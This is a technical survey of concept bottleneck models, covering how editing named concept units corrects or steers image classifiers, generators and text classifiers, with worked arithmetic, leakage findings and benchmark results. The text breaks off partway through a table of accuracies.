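# Concept bottlenecks in language models and image generators as a means of controlled editing

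## Concept bottlenecks and what it means to edit one

A concept bottleneck is a neural network layer whose units stand for properties that a person can recognise and name, such as "red wing" or "bone spur". The rest of the network computes its output from this layer. A user can therefore read the number the network has assigned to a concept, overwrite it and see how the output changes, without altering the network's weights. Early versions, for recognising faces and animals, date from 2009, but ordinary networks soon became more accurate. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues introduced the modern form in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), applying it to knee x-rays and photographs of birds. Researchers have since put such layers into text classifiers, image generators, protein models and large language models.

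Koh and colleagues write the network as two functions, g and f. The function g takes an input x, such as the pixels of an x-ray, and returns k numbers called concept values, one for each concept. The function f takes only those values and returns the prediction, so the whole network is f(g(x)). The x-ray task had ten concepts, which were clinical measures such as the narrowing of the joint space, and the prediction was a grade for the severity of arthritis. The bird task had 112 yes-or-no attributes as its concepts, and the prediction was one of 200 species.

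To build such a network out of an existing one, Koh and colleagues resize one of its layers to k units and train those units to match human labels. Every training example therefore needs two kinds of label, the true concept values c and the true answer y, and each gives rise to a loss, a number that training tries to make small. The concept loss measures how far g(x) lies from c. The task loss measures how far f(g(x)) lies from y. Trained jointly, the network minimises

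task loss + λ × (concept loss, summed over the k concepts)

where λ sets how much a mislabelled concept costs compared with a wrong answer. As λ approaches zero, nothing holds the units to their names any more, and what remains is an ordinary network with one narrow layer. A very large λ fixes the units to their labels, and f has to make do with what they supply. It is also possible to train the two functions apart, with f learning from the true concept values instead of the predicted ones.

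### Changing one value

The effect of an edit is easiest to see when f is linear, meaning that each class gets a weighted sum of the concept values. Take an invented bird classifier with two concepts and two classes:

cardinal = 2.5 × red wing − 1.0 × hooked beak + 0.3

hawk = 0.5 × red wing + 1.5 × hooked beak + 0.1

For one photograph, g returns 0.2 for "red wing" and 0.6 for "hooked beak". The cardinal score is 0.5 − 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.2 and the hawk score is 0.1 + 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.1, so the classifier outputs "hawk". A birdwatcher looks at the photograph, sees that the wing is clearly red, and changes the first value from 0.2 to 1. The cardinal score rises by 2.5 × 0.8 = 2.0, to 2.2. The hawk score rises by only 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, to 1.5, so the classifier now outputs "cardinal".

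The product of weight and value is the concept's contribution to the class. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) uses this product to explain the decisions of text classifiers. A user can also use it to predict the effect of an edit before making it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) requires the change that an explanation predicts to match the change that the edit produces, and calls this requirement agreement. The match is exact when f is linear. With a deeper f, such as the three-layer network in the x-ray task, nobody can read the effect off a single weight.

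An edit of this kind changes a number in the network and does not imply that the concept causes the outcome in the world. Koh and colleagues give the example of a swollen knee. Swelling may not cause arthritis, but if the two are correlated, correcting a wrong value for "swelling" can still improve the predicted grade.

The new value must also be on the scale that f was trained on. In the bird classifier of Koh and colleagues, the inputs to f were often raw scores that had not been converted to probabilities between 0 and 1, so setting a score to 1 would have had no particular meaning. They used the 95th percentile of the scores in the training data for "present" and the 5th percentile for "absent". A value far outside the training range is off-distribution, and training gives no assurance about how f will respond to it.

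### Correction and steering

The birdwatcher's edit was a correction. The wing's color and the bird's species are facts that don't depend on the network, so an experimenter can check both the concept values and the final answer against them. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues, 2025), for instance, reports concept accuracy, the share of concept values that are right, and target accuracy, the share of final answers that are right. In experiments, the "expert" is usually the dataset, which supplies the true value of whatever concept the experimenter picks. On both of the original tasks, such corrections made predictions more accurate.

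An image generator offers no such check, because when it has drawn a face from random noise and a user asks for a smile, there is no fact about whether that face should be smiling. *Concept Bottleneck Generative Models* (Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues, 2024) accordingly describes an edit as replacing the predicted probability of a concept with the desired one. This is steering, which means pushing the output toward or away from a concept the user has chosen. It succeeds if the output shows the concept and is otherwise unharmed. Both conditions matter equally, since a generator that produced the same smiling face for every request for a smile would be of little use.

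Editing a concept can correct an error only if the concept has a true value, and one model can contain concepts with and without one. Sun and colleagues built a chatbot with four named units. Two of them register whether the user's question is benign or harmful, and a person could correct these because the question is one or the other. The other two set whether the reply is benign or toxic, so a person who edits them is expressing a preference.

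Steering is also harder to carry out than correction. Hoffmann and colleagues divide an intervention into a policy, which picks the concepts to change, and a strategy, which picks their new values. For a correction, the strategy is mostly to copy the true values. For steering, somebody has to find the values that produce the requested output, and the highest possible value is often a poor choice.

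### Why a generator needs a side channel

A classifier can pass everything through its named concepts because it only has to output a class label. A list of 112 attributes is enough to tell 200 species apart. But a generator has to produce every detail of its output. One of the datasets that Ismail and colleagues used consists of 64-by-64-pixel photographs of faces, each with 40 labelled attributes and 12,288 colour values. A decoder that received only the 40 attributes would have to produce the same face for any two people who shared them. Ismail and colleagues say that a designer may well have concepts for hair colour, eye colour and skin tone, but cannot feasibly list concepts that cover every aspect of a face.

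Text has the same problem. Sun and colleagues trained one of their language models on news, with four concepts: world, sport, business and technology. Those four numbers might be enough to pick an article's subject, but not to pick each word. Even a much longer list can fall short. Madsen and colleagues, at the company Guide Labs, assembled a library of more than 33,000 named concepts for a language model with eight billion parameters. They also gave it three times as many unnamed units, plus a residual that carries whatever all these units together fail to reproduce. When they tried leaving the residual out, the model lost enough ability that they put it back.

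Any path that carries information past the named concepts is a side channel. *Interpretable and Steerable Molecular Graph Generation using Concept Bottlenecks* (2026) credits *Concept Bottleneck Generative Models* with introducing the first generators with a concept bottleneck, and those generators already had a side channel.

A side channel can also carry the named concepts, which can make edits to them less effective. Suppose the invented bird classifier gains an unnamed unit that happens to track wing colour and also has a value of 0.2 for this photograph. Training might then split the old weight of 2.5 into 0.5 for the named unit and 2.0 for the unnamed one. The cardinal score before any edit is still 0.2. But when the birdwatcher sets "red wing" to 1, the score rises by 0.4 instead of 2.0. It reaches only 0.6, below the hawk's 1.5, so the classifier still answers "hawk" even though the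 concept value is now correct. The two classifiers would have the same accuracy if they were tested without edits.

Koh and colleagues anticipated this problem in 2020. They wrote that one can no longer cleanly intervene on a single concept when there is a direct path from input to output, and they suggested an additional loss to keep the path from using the named concepts. Every later design for generators uses some version of this idea. Ismail and colleagues penalise overlap between named and unnamed vectors, while Sun and colleagues train the unnamed units so that a small classifier cannot recover the concepts from them. The success of an edit in a generator depends heavily on how well the named concepts are separated from the rest.

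### Scoring a steered output

Without a true value to compare against, experimenters have to inspect the output, and one way to do so is with an outside classifier. Ismail and colleagues trained a classifier for each concept on real images and kept only those that were at least 98% accurate on images held back from training. They then collected 1,000 generated images in which the classifier found the concept absent, switched the concept on in the generator, and counted how many of the new images the classifier recognised as showing it. High accuracy on real photographs is reassuring, but it does not show how the classifier behaves on damaged images.

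Sun and colleagues did the same for text with a separately trained classifier. They also measured the quality of the text by its perplexity under another language model. Perplexity is low when that model assigns a high probability to each next word, and it rises steeply when the text is not fluent.

Outside classifiers need training data for every concept, which is impractical when there are hundreds of them. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, a benchmark for steering language models, instead ask a second language model to act as judge. The judge gives each response 0, 1 or 2 points for how well it includes the concept, for how well it relates to the user's instruction, and for its fluency. Madsen and colleagues use a simpler version with two scores, concept and quality, and combine them into their harmonic mean:

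harmonic score = 2 / (1/concept + 1/quality)

If either score is zero, the fraction is undefined, and *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) states the usual convention of setting the result to zero.

An ordinary average of the concept and quality scores can hide bad writing, as two invented examples show. One method pushes the concept so strongly that its texts are full of it but barely readable, and it scores 1.9 for concept and 0.2 for quality. Another scores 1.1 for concept and 1.0 for quality. Both have an ordinary average of 1.05, but the first has a harmonic score of 0.36 and the second 1.05. Without the quality score, the first method would rank higher, because concept judges are usually told to overlook bad writing. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), for example, instructs its judge to look only for the concept and to disregard grammar, coherence and fluency.

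Such cases occur in practice. In *Retrieval is Enough* (2026), one steering method reached an average concept relevance of 0.78 at its best settings, but its best score on the harmonic mean of concept, instruction-following and fluency was 0.20. Settings strong enough to bring out an unusual concept also ruined the text.

The evaluation procedure can affect the scores. Wu and colleagues choose the steering strength on half of the instructions and report scores on the other half, because choosing the best strength on the same prompts used for scoring would inflate every method's score. The order of averaging also matters. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) takes the harmonic mean for each generated text and then averages, whereas the figures of Madsen and colleagues match the harmonic mean of the averages. If half of a method's texts were on-topic gibberish (2 for topic, 0 for fluency) and half were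 fluent but off-topic (0 and 2), the method would score 0 under the first procedure and 1 under the second.

*MetaSteer* (2026) compared three judges from different companies and found that they disagreed modestly about absolute scores but largely agreed on which methods were better. That supports comparisons within a study more than comparisons between studies that used different judges. For *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), human raters scored 296 responses on the same three criteria as the judge in *AxBench*, and they rated fluency before learning what the concept was. The study excluded concepts such as punctuation marks, where successful steering looks just like broken text. A high quality score also doesn't establish that a response is "otherwise unharmed". Under the coherence instructions in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026), a completely false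 answer can earn full marks.

Reading the model's own concept layer doesn't show whether an edit worked, because the layer sits upstream of the output and holds whatever number the user wrote into it, whether or not the later layers respond. Bing and Shao (2026) demonstrate this problem in *The Illusion of Control*. Their language models write reviews from a concept code, the full vector of values passed to the generator, which covers four attributes such as sentiment and tense. They searched for and found codes that the model's own concept classifiers assigned to the requested attributes. According to outside classifiers, however, the resulting texts had the right attributes between 41% and 47% of the time, where chance gives about 42.5%. Running the finished output back through the concept layer would be a fairer test, but still a weak one, because if the unit for "red wing" has in fact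 learned to respond to forest backgrounds, it will activate for an image of a forest whether or not the image shows a red wing.

Most of the early evidence that edits to a concept layer work comes from corrections to image classifiers, which have true values to copy and can work without a side channel. Generators have neither advantage, so the evidence may not carry over to them. Whether a concept layer is worth the labels and training it requires is also an open question. The main alternative is to steer a dense model, one trained with no requirement that its internal units be interpretable, through a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites the trained model's internal states as sums of a few learned features. Those features need no concept labels during training and are named only afterwards.

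## What intervention experiments on image classifiers found

Much of the evidence on editing concept values comes from two datasets whose labels differ in a way that affects the results. In the knee data of Koh and colleagues, radiologists graded ten concepts separately on each of 36,369 x-rays, so two knees with equally severe arthritis can have different grades for bone spurs. The 11,788 bird photographs came with noisy labels, which Koh and colleagues cleaned by majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data had black wings, they relabelled every crow as black-winged. The labels therefore describe the species rather than the individual bird, and correcting all 112 concepts comes close to giving the model the answer. When Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) corrected every concept on the bird data in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck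 Models*, the error fell to zero.

### Accuracy before and after corrections

Koh and colleagues trained their networks in three ways. In independent training, g learns to predict the concept labels, f learns to predict the answer from the true concept values, and the two are combined only at test time. In sequential training, f learns from the trained g's predictions, including its mistakes. Joint training minimises the combined loss, with λ set to 1 for the x-rays and 0.01 for the birds. For comparison, they trained a standard network of the same shape without concept labels. The x-ray errors below are root mean square errors on a severity scale from 0 to 3, and the bird errors are the share of photographs given the wrong species.

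| Training | X-ray error | Bird error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| No concept labels | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck therefore cost nothing on the x-rays and somewhere between two and seven percentage points on the birds.

A simulated expert then corrected the concepts on test images. For the x-rays, the expert followed a fixed order that Koh and colleagues had worked out on separate data. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. For the birds, the expert corrected whole groups of attributes at once, because anyone who looks at a wing can answer every question about its colour. The expert took the groups in random order and skipped any part of the bird that was not visible. Accuracy also rose substantially for the birds, but only after several groups had been corrected.

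Corrections did not improve the jointly trained bird model, which had been the most accurate of the three. Koh and colleagues suspected that this was partly because they had entered percentile scores in place of true values. When they retrained the model so that f took probabilities as input, corrections worked, but the error before any correction rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

The x-ray models showed a similar trade-off. Independent training gave slightly worse predictions than the other two schemes without intervention, but the best predictions once the expert had replaced all ten concepts. Koh and colleagues attribute this to the values used to train f. Independent training uses true concept values, like those an expert supplies. The other schemes train f on predicted values, which have a different distribution, so each correction moves the input further from f's training data.

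Two further results are harder to explain. A joint x-ray model with λ lowered to 0.01 got slightly worse when the expert corrected it. When Koh and colleagues replaced the three-layer f with a linear one, corrections helped less, even though accuracy beforehand was about the same, and they had no explanation for this. The finding is inconvenient because a linear f is what lets users predict the effect of an edit. It also means that high accuracy on concepts and labels does not guarantee that a model will respond well to edits.

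### Which concept to correct first

Correcting concepts in random order wastes an expert's time. Shin and colleagues compared several rules for choosing which concept to correct next. The simplest picks the concept whose predicted probability is closest to 0.5, where the prediction is least certain. On the bird images, this rule halved the error after 12 corrections, while random order needed 43. When each correction covered a whole group of attributes, the gap narrowed, with the rule needing 7 of the 28 groups and random order needing 11.

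A more elaborate rule asks how much the answer would move. Let p be the predicted probability that a concept is present. The rule computes the network's answer with the concept set to absent and again with it set to present, measures how far each lies from the current answer, and weights the two distances by their probabilities:

expected change = (1 − p) × distance if absent + p × distance if present

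This takes two extra runs of f for every concept, which is a small burden compared with the demand on a specialist's attention. The method did best on SkinCon, a set of skin-disease images, though its lead over random order was smaller than the uncertainty rule's lead on the birds. Shin and colleagues also found that it helps to share a budget of corrections across a batch of images, so that the hard cases get more corrections.

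On SkinCon, correcting concepts raised the average error of the sequentially and jointly trained networks under every rule for choosing which concepts to correct. Shin and colleagues suspected leakage, meaning that a concept value carries information beyond the concept it is named for.

### How a concept value comes to carry too much

A simple test for leakage is to shrink the bottleneck until it should no longer work. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained x-ray models with a single concept each and compared them with an "oracle" that predicts the arthritis grade from the true value of that concept. For one of the ten concepts, the oracle's error was 0.80 and the joint model's was 0.44. Across all ten, the joint models' errors were between 0.44 and 0.50, barely worse than the 0.42 of a joint model with the full set, so a single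 number labelled as one clinical measure was carrying most of the network's information about the knee.

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe how this can happen with an animal classifier that has the concepts "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so the true values cannot separate them. But g can see which animal it is looking at, and joint training rewards it for passing that on. Here is a version with invented numbers. For a cat, g returns 0.95 for fur and 0.90 for tail, and for a dog it returns 0.90 and 0.95. All four values are close to 1, so the concept loss hardly rises, and anyone who rounds them would call them correct. Meanwhile f learns the rule

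cat score = 20 × (fur − tail)

which gives +1 for the cat and −1 for the dog. The network now classifies both correctly from two concepts that say nothing about the difference.

Now a user sees that the dog has fur and sets that value to 1. The score becomes 20 × (1 − 0.95) = +1, and the network's answer changes from "dog" to "cat", even though the user supplied a true value. If the user then sets the tail to 1 as well, the score is 0 and the network can no longer tell the animals apart, because the corrections have erased the small differences it relied on.

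Joint training is not the only cause. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained g and f sequentially, so g was not trained on the final task. The concepts were "is a four" and "is a five", the task was to tell odd digits from even ones, and the data contained no fours or fives. The true concept values were therefore the same for every image and would have left f at 50% accuracy, but f reached 69%. The probability that g assigns to "four" depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between fours and everything else, so it carries information about the image's shape even when no image is a four.

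The problem is worse when the bottleneck lacks a concept the task needs. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues generated data with three independent yes-or-no concepts, where the correct answer was "yes" if at least two of them held. They gave the network units for only two. A predictor that received the true values of those two ranked a random "yes" case above a random "no" case 87.5% of the time, the best score possible from two concepts. The jointly trained bottleneck did so 99.9% of the time, so its two units must also have carried information about the third concept. Replacing both units' values with the true ones would remove that information.

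*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) calls leakage a form of shortcut learning and traces it to concept sets that do not contain everything the input reveals about the label. However, Havasi and colleagues found leakage even with complete sets. They attribute this to the concept predictor g, which usually predicts each concept separately and so cannot express that fur and scales exclude each other. The differences between the predicted values can make up for this.

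A low average concept error can hide how rarely a model gets every concept right. Koh and colleagues reported an average concept error of 3.1% for a joint bird model with λ at 0.01, or three to four wrong concepts out of 112 per photograph on average. In the replication by Havasi and colleagues, a joint model with the same setting named the right species for 82.1% of the photographs but got all 112 concepts right for only 0.1% of them.

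Havasi and colleagues also found that the accuracy of sequential and joint models fell quickly as they corrected more concepts, whereas Koh and colleagues had seen their sequential bird model improve. Havasi and colleagues set the corrected concepts to probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, while Koh and colleagues used percentiles of the training scores, which may account for some of the disagreement.

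### Building models that respond to corrections

The most direct repair is to give f only yes-or-no concept values. This "hard" bottleneck prevents extra information from passing through the decimals, but it loses some accuracy. Havasi and colleagues recovered most of that accuracy by predicting the concepts in sequence, with each prediction using the earlier ones. On the bird photographs, this raised the share with every concept right from 68.0% to 81.4%, and species accuracy from 79.5% to 81.7%. Corrections then improved the predictions, as intended. Hard values do not fully solve the problem, however. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can capture a surprising amount of information about simple images such as digits.

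Havasi and colleagues added a side channel of unnamed yes-or-no units to models with incomplete concept sets. The channel mostly did not weaken edits, although Koh and colleagues had worried that such a channel would. On a task that scores hospital patients' vital signs, corrections worked exactly as well as in a model trained with every concept. On the bird task, they were less effective only when the model had one or two groups of named concepts.

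In *Concept Embedding Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) used a different side channel, adding ordinary continuous units to a jointly trained bottleneck. Corrections then had little effect on its accuracy, the opposite of what Havasi and colleagues found. One likely reason is that Havasi and colleagues trained f on true concept values alongside the unnamed ones. This encouraged f to rely on the named concepts and meant that an expert's correction resembled its training data.

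The concept embedding model itself replaces each number with a vector. For every concept, the network computes two vectors from the image, one for "present" (c⁺) and one for "absent" (c⁻). It also predicts a probability p that the concept is present, and passes on the mixture

p × c⁺ + (1 − p) × c⁻

If p is 0.1 and an expert knows that the concept is present, the expert sets p to 1, so f receives only c⁺. Because both vectors come from the image, they can contain details that none of the concepts describe, and those details remain after the edit.

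Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues make corrections part of training, because an architecture like this won't necessarily respond to them otherwise. At each step, each concept's predicted probability has a 25% chance of being replaced by the true value. When that happens, feedback from the final task adjusts only the vector that matches the true value. This procedure, called RandInt, made corrections markedly more effective for this architecture, but not for the other kinds of bottleneck in the study.

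Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also fed the model wrong values and found that it could tolerate a few, probably because even the wrong vector still contains useful information about the image. This tolerance is useful for corrections, since experts make mistakes, but it would be a weakness for steering. A user who asks for something the network does not detect in the input is also supplying a wrong value, but wants it to take effect.

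RandInt treats all concepts alike and penalises a wrong answer equally however much help the model has had. Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Receive Help*, changed both of these things in a model called IntCEM. During training, it simulates an expert who corrects T concepts in a row, and the task loss becomes

(loss before the corrections + γᵀ × loss after them) / (1 + γᵀ)

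With γ at 1.1, for example, a mistake after ten corrections counts about 2.6 times as much as a mistake at the start. A second component learns to choose which concept to correct next. It learns by imitating a rule that always picks the correction that raises the probability of the right answer most. This rule can be used in training because the right answer is known. In experiments by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, IntCEM clearly outperformed earlier models when it received corrections.

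Corrections can also do more if one of them informs the others. Stochastic concept bottleneck models, which Vandenhirtz and colleagues introduced in 2024, treat the concepts' raw scores as draws from a joint normal distribution, whose covariances record which concepts tend to occur together. When an expert fixes one score, the others move to their conditional means:

new mean = old mean + (covariance / variance of the corrected score) × (corrected score − its old mean)

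Suppose that "red wing" has a mean score of −1.4 (a probability of 0.20) with a variance of 4, that "red tail" has a mean of −1.0 (0.27), and that their covariance is 2. If an expert sets "red wing" to 4.6 (0.99), the mean for "red tail" rises by 2/4 × 6.0 = 3.0, to 2.0 (0.88), without the expert having to look at the tail.

Hoffmann and colleagues add this covariance post hoc to a trained bottleneck model, without changing its other weights. On the birds, training the extra module took about 12 minutes, against more than two hours for a stochastic model trained from scratch. They measure the effect of corrections by the area under the curve of accuracy against the number of corrections, where 1 is perfect. The ordinary bottleneck scored 0.955, the stochastic model 0.967 and the post-hoc version 0.968. Including corrections in the module's training raised that to 0.970 but took nearly four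 hours, so the method lost its main advantage, speed. The model trained from scratch also stayed ahead of the 12-minute version for the first few corrections, which are the ones a busy expert would make. The study used only the bird data, where every photograph of a species has identical concept labels. Correlations between concepts are unusually strong there, so the gains could well be smaller on other datasets.

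### Editing a classifier that has no bottleneck

All of these models need a concept layer. The alternative is to train a probe, a small model that reads a concept from the internal state of an ordinary classifier. Koh and colleagues tried this on the bird images and got an average concept error of 9%, compared with 3% for a bottleneck. They also pointed out a more basic difficulty, which is that researchers can find a combination of units that predicts a concept without knowing how to change those units so that only that concept changes.

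Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues addressed this difficulty in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024). Their method searches for an internal state close to the original from which the probe predicts the concept value the user wants. The rest of the classifier then runs from that new state. They also fine-tune the classifier so that such edits reduce its error. If the probe relies on something that merely accompanies the concept, the search may change that instead of what the classifier uses.

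### Corrections on unfamiliar images

Help from an expert should be most valuable when an image is unlike the training data, such as a noisy x-ray that a radiologist can still read. Bottleneck models have some advantage on such images even without corrections. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The standard network got 62.7% of the test images wrong, and the joint bottleneck got 48.2% wrong. Several species share each concept, so each concept appeared on several backgrounds during training.

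Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) tested whether corrections still work on such images in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, which they believe is the first study of the question. They added specks of black and white noise to test images and corrected the concepts in random order. Once every concept was corrected, the plain bottleneck of Koh and colleagues was as accurate on noisy images as on clean ones, but concept embedding models did not recover. In the plain model, a correction overwrites the concept's value with a constant, so nothing of the noisy image is left. In an embedding model, the correction selects the vector c⁺, which the network computed from the noisy image, so the vector is itself off-distribution. The paper calls this leakage poisoning.

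Simply removing the leak lowers accuracy when concepts are missing. With only a quarter of the bird concepts available, the plain bottleneck was 56.5% accurate on clean images, while the embedding model, which benefits from leakage, was 74.4% accurate. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues against treating all leakage as undesirable.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues proposed MixCEM, a model that reduces the leak when the network is unsure. Each concept vector is the sum of a fixed part, the same for all images, and a part computed from the image. The model multiplies the second part by 1 − H(p), where H(p) is the entropy of the predicted probability p, a measure of uncertainty that runs from 0 to 1. The image-specific part disappears at p = 0.5, where the entropy is 1, and about half of it remains at p = 0.9. Noisy images tend to produce uncertain predictions,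 so their concept vectors consist mostly of the fixed part, and corrections to them work as they do in a plain bottleneck.

The largest improvement came on an animal dataset with only a tenth of its concepts, where MixCEM's accuracy on noisy images with corrected concepts was up to about 48% higher than the embedding model's and 41% higher than IntCEM's. Training with corrections, as IntCEM does, was evidently not enough to protect it from the noise. MixCEM does not always regain its accuracy on clean images, and it helps little when the noise is so bad that the expert cannot recognise the concept either.

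### Corrections in words

In every model described so far, a user can only change the values of concepts chosen before training. *Chat-CBM* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) replaces f with a large language model that takes the concepts' names as input. An ordinary bottleneck model first predicts the concepts and shortlists likely classes. The language model then picks a class using the names of the concepts predicted to be present, the shortlist, a few worked examples and, optionally, a description of each class.

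He and colleagues illustrate the possible edits with a photograph of a crested auklet, a seabird, which the system first misclassifies as a rhinoceros auklet. The user can correct concepts in the usual way, by writing that the eye is white and the bill orange-red. The user can also mention a feature the model has no concept for, a feather that arches forward over the bill, or tell the model to compare all the concepts instead of relying on one or two. Each of these messages leads to the correct classification.

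Before any edits, the language model raised accuracy on the birds from 75.2% to 81.5% and on a set of animal photographs from 92.3% to 96.4%, but lowered it from 98.8% to 98.6% on a third dataset. These figures show that the language model is a good classifier, but they do not measure how much a typical user's message helps. The auklet example is a single, favourable case.

One drawback of this design is that the language model must choose from the shortlist. If the right species is missing, a message about a feather can't add it unless the user also edits the numbers that produced the list. Another drawback is that users can no longer work out what an edit will do by looking at a weight. The model writes out its reasoning, but that text may not match the process that produced the answer.

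### When corrections helped

The supplied values have to be true. Shin and colleagues took bird photographs on which the network had predicted every concept correctly, so corrections should have changed nothing. They followed a common practice of entering "absent" for any part that was not visible. The error rose to more than seven times its original level, because these entries could be false. A black tern whose wing is hidden, for example, still has black wings. The cleaned labels of the bird data cause a related problem. Most black terns in the dataset have black underparts, but a few have white ones, and for those the "correction" that produces the right species is false. Newer work is replacing human labels with ones written by language models, which add another source of error. Li and Huai (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, warn that such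 labels can name features that are irrelevant or not in the image, and that training usually treats them as fact. Nearly all of these experiments used a simulated expert who makes no mistakes, so they show what perfect corrections can achieve.

The concepts must also capture nearly all the information the task requires. When Shin and colleagues hid half of the relevant concepts in artificial data, the error was still about 13% after every available correction, compared with zero when nothing was hidden. On the skin images, it was still about 29%. Havasi and colleagues propose checking for this before deployment with a completeness score, which divides the information the concepts give about the label by the information the concepts and the image give together. A score of 1 means that the image adds no information about the label beyond what the concepts give.

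For edits to work, leakage must be low or must survive the edit without doing harm. Correcting a concept value destroys any leaked information encoded in its decimals. Leaked information in a vector computed from the image survives the correction, which helps the classifier on familiar images but hurts it on unfamiliar ones.

Finally, f must have been trained on the kind of values that an expert supplies. Independent training is the simplest way to do this, since it trains f only on true values, and Shin and colleagues found that corrections were generally most effective under that scheme. RandInt and IntCEM instead simulate corrections during training. Training a model only to predict well does not reward it for responding to edits, and several of the most accurate models performed worse when their concept values were corrected.

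## Editing text classifiers through named concepts

Concept labels are harder to collect for text than for images. An annotator can see the colour of a bird's wing at a glance, but may have to read a whole review to tell whether the reviewer liked the service. Researchers have therefore used language models to propose concepts, label them, or both. As a result, the "true" value that a simulated expert supplies is often a label generated by another model.

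### The first text bottlenecks

Tan, Yuan and colleagues described an early system in *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks* (2023). They started with pretrained models such as BERT and RoBERTa, which turn a text into a long vector, and added a small concept layer followed by a linear classifier. They added a new layer because shrinking one of the model's own layers to a handful of units, as Koh and colleagues had done for images, would have damaged the vector. Their main dataset was restaurant reviews, and the task was to predict each review's rating from one to five stars. Each concept could be positive, negative or unknown.

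People had labelled four concepts in these reviews: food, ambiance, service and noise. ChatGPT proposed others, such as waiting time and menu variety, and labelled them too. Its labels for the original four matched the human ones 69% to 79% of the time. Simply adding machine-labelled reviews to the training data lowered the accuracy of the RoBERTa bottleneck from 71.0% to 69.9%. The full method, C3M, which trains on blends of human-labelled and machine-labelled examples, reached 72.9%.

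Tan and colleagues corrected a concept by replacing its score with a percentile of the training scores, as Koh and colleagues had done, and added the 50th percentile for "unknown". Accuracy rose substantially as they corrected more concepts. It fell when they entered random values instead, though two wrong values did little harm. They published these results only as curves, but also described one example, a four-star review of a bakery in Las Vegas. The classifier predicted five stars and missed what the review implied about the waiting time and the waiting area. Replacing both values with ChatGPT's labels changed the prediction to the correct four stars, even though a human check later found that ChatGPT had mislabelled the waiting area. Fixing that label left the prediction at four stars.

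*Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck* (Ludan, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) uses GPT-4 in place of a trained concept layer. In its Text Bottleneck Models, GPT-4 assigns each text a value for each concept, and a linear layer predicts the answer from those values. GPT-4 also finds the concepts, looking in each round at the examples that the current linear layer gets most wrong. A user could overwrite one of GPT-4's values and recompute the prediction with simple arithmetic. But every new text requires more calls to GPT-4, and the study's datasets had only about 250 examples each. *ClinStructor* (2025), a system for clinical notes, drops the repeated rounds because of their cost and extracts all its features in one pass.

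*Sparsity-Guided Holistic Explanation for LLMs with Interpretable Inference-Time Intervention* by Tan, Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed correcting a concept prediction by changing which weights produce it. They objected that overwriting a concept value leaves the faulty computation unchanged, so the model will repeat the mistake if given the same text again. Their model gives each concept its own mask, which selects the weights of the pretrained model used to predict that concept. When the prediction is wrong, the method switches off the least useful of the selected weights and switches on an equal number of promising ones.

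On the restaurant reviews, this improved both concept and rating predictions for a small version of BERT. The best setting swapped 1% of the weights out and another 1% in. These results are also shown as curves, and they are hard to compare with ordinary corrections because the method requires knowing which concept predictions are wrong, and its changes carry over to later texts. That makes it closer to a little further training than to an edit of one value.

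### A classifier in five steps

Using a language model to label texts becomes impractical for large datasets. DBpedia, a collection of encyclopaedia entries sorted into 14 classes, has 560,000 training texts. With 476 concepts, a separate query for each pair of text and concept would take more than 266 million calls. Sun and colleagues avoid this in the classification version of their model, which they build in five steps.

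First, they ask ChatGPT, one class at a time, for features common in texts of that class. For negative reviews on Yelp, where customers rate businesses, they gave four examples, including "overpriced" and "unappetizing food", and asked for 100 more. Each concept therefore belongs to the class ChatGPT proposed it for.

Second, they score every concept against every text with a sentence-embedding model E, which maps texts of similar meaning to similar vectors:

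score of concept i = E(concept i) · E(text)

This took about 1.7 hours for the whole of DBpedia, whereas a language model needed 8.8 hours to label just 1,000 of its texts.

Third comes a step called automatic concept correction. Despite its name, it is not a user's correction, since it changes the labels before training begins:

target for concept i = its score, if the score is positive and concept i belongs to the text's true class; otherwise 0

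Fourth, they train the pretrained model and a new concept layer together, so that the layer's output for each text is as similar as possible to the vector of targets. Fifth, they set any negative concept values to zero and train a linear layer to predict the class. Its loss is the usual classification loss plus a penalty on the weights w:

λ × (α × sum of |w| + (1 − α)/2 × sum of w²)

With α at 0.99, nearly all of the penalty is on the absolute size of the weights. This makes many weights exactly zero, so each class has fewer concepts to inspect.

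The test accuracies below are percentages for models built on RoBERTa. SST2 contains sentences from film reviews, and AG News contains news items on four topics. The third row shows a model that stands in for the two older systems. It was trained on 1,000 texts per dataset that a language model had labelled.

| Model | SST2 | Yelp | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without step three | 90.1 | 93.1 | 90.1 | 98.3 |
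| With step three | 94.1 | 98.1 | 94.5 | 99.3 |
| Language-model labels | 92.7 | 95.3 | 89.7 | 98.4 |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa, no concepts | 94.6 | 97.8 | 95.1 | 99.2 |

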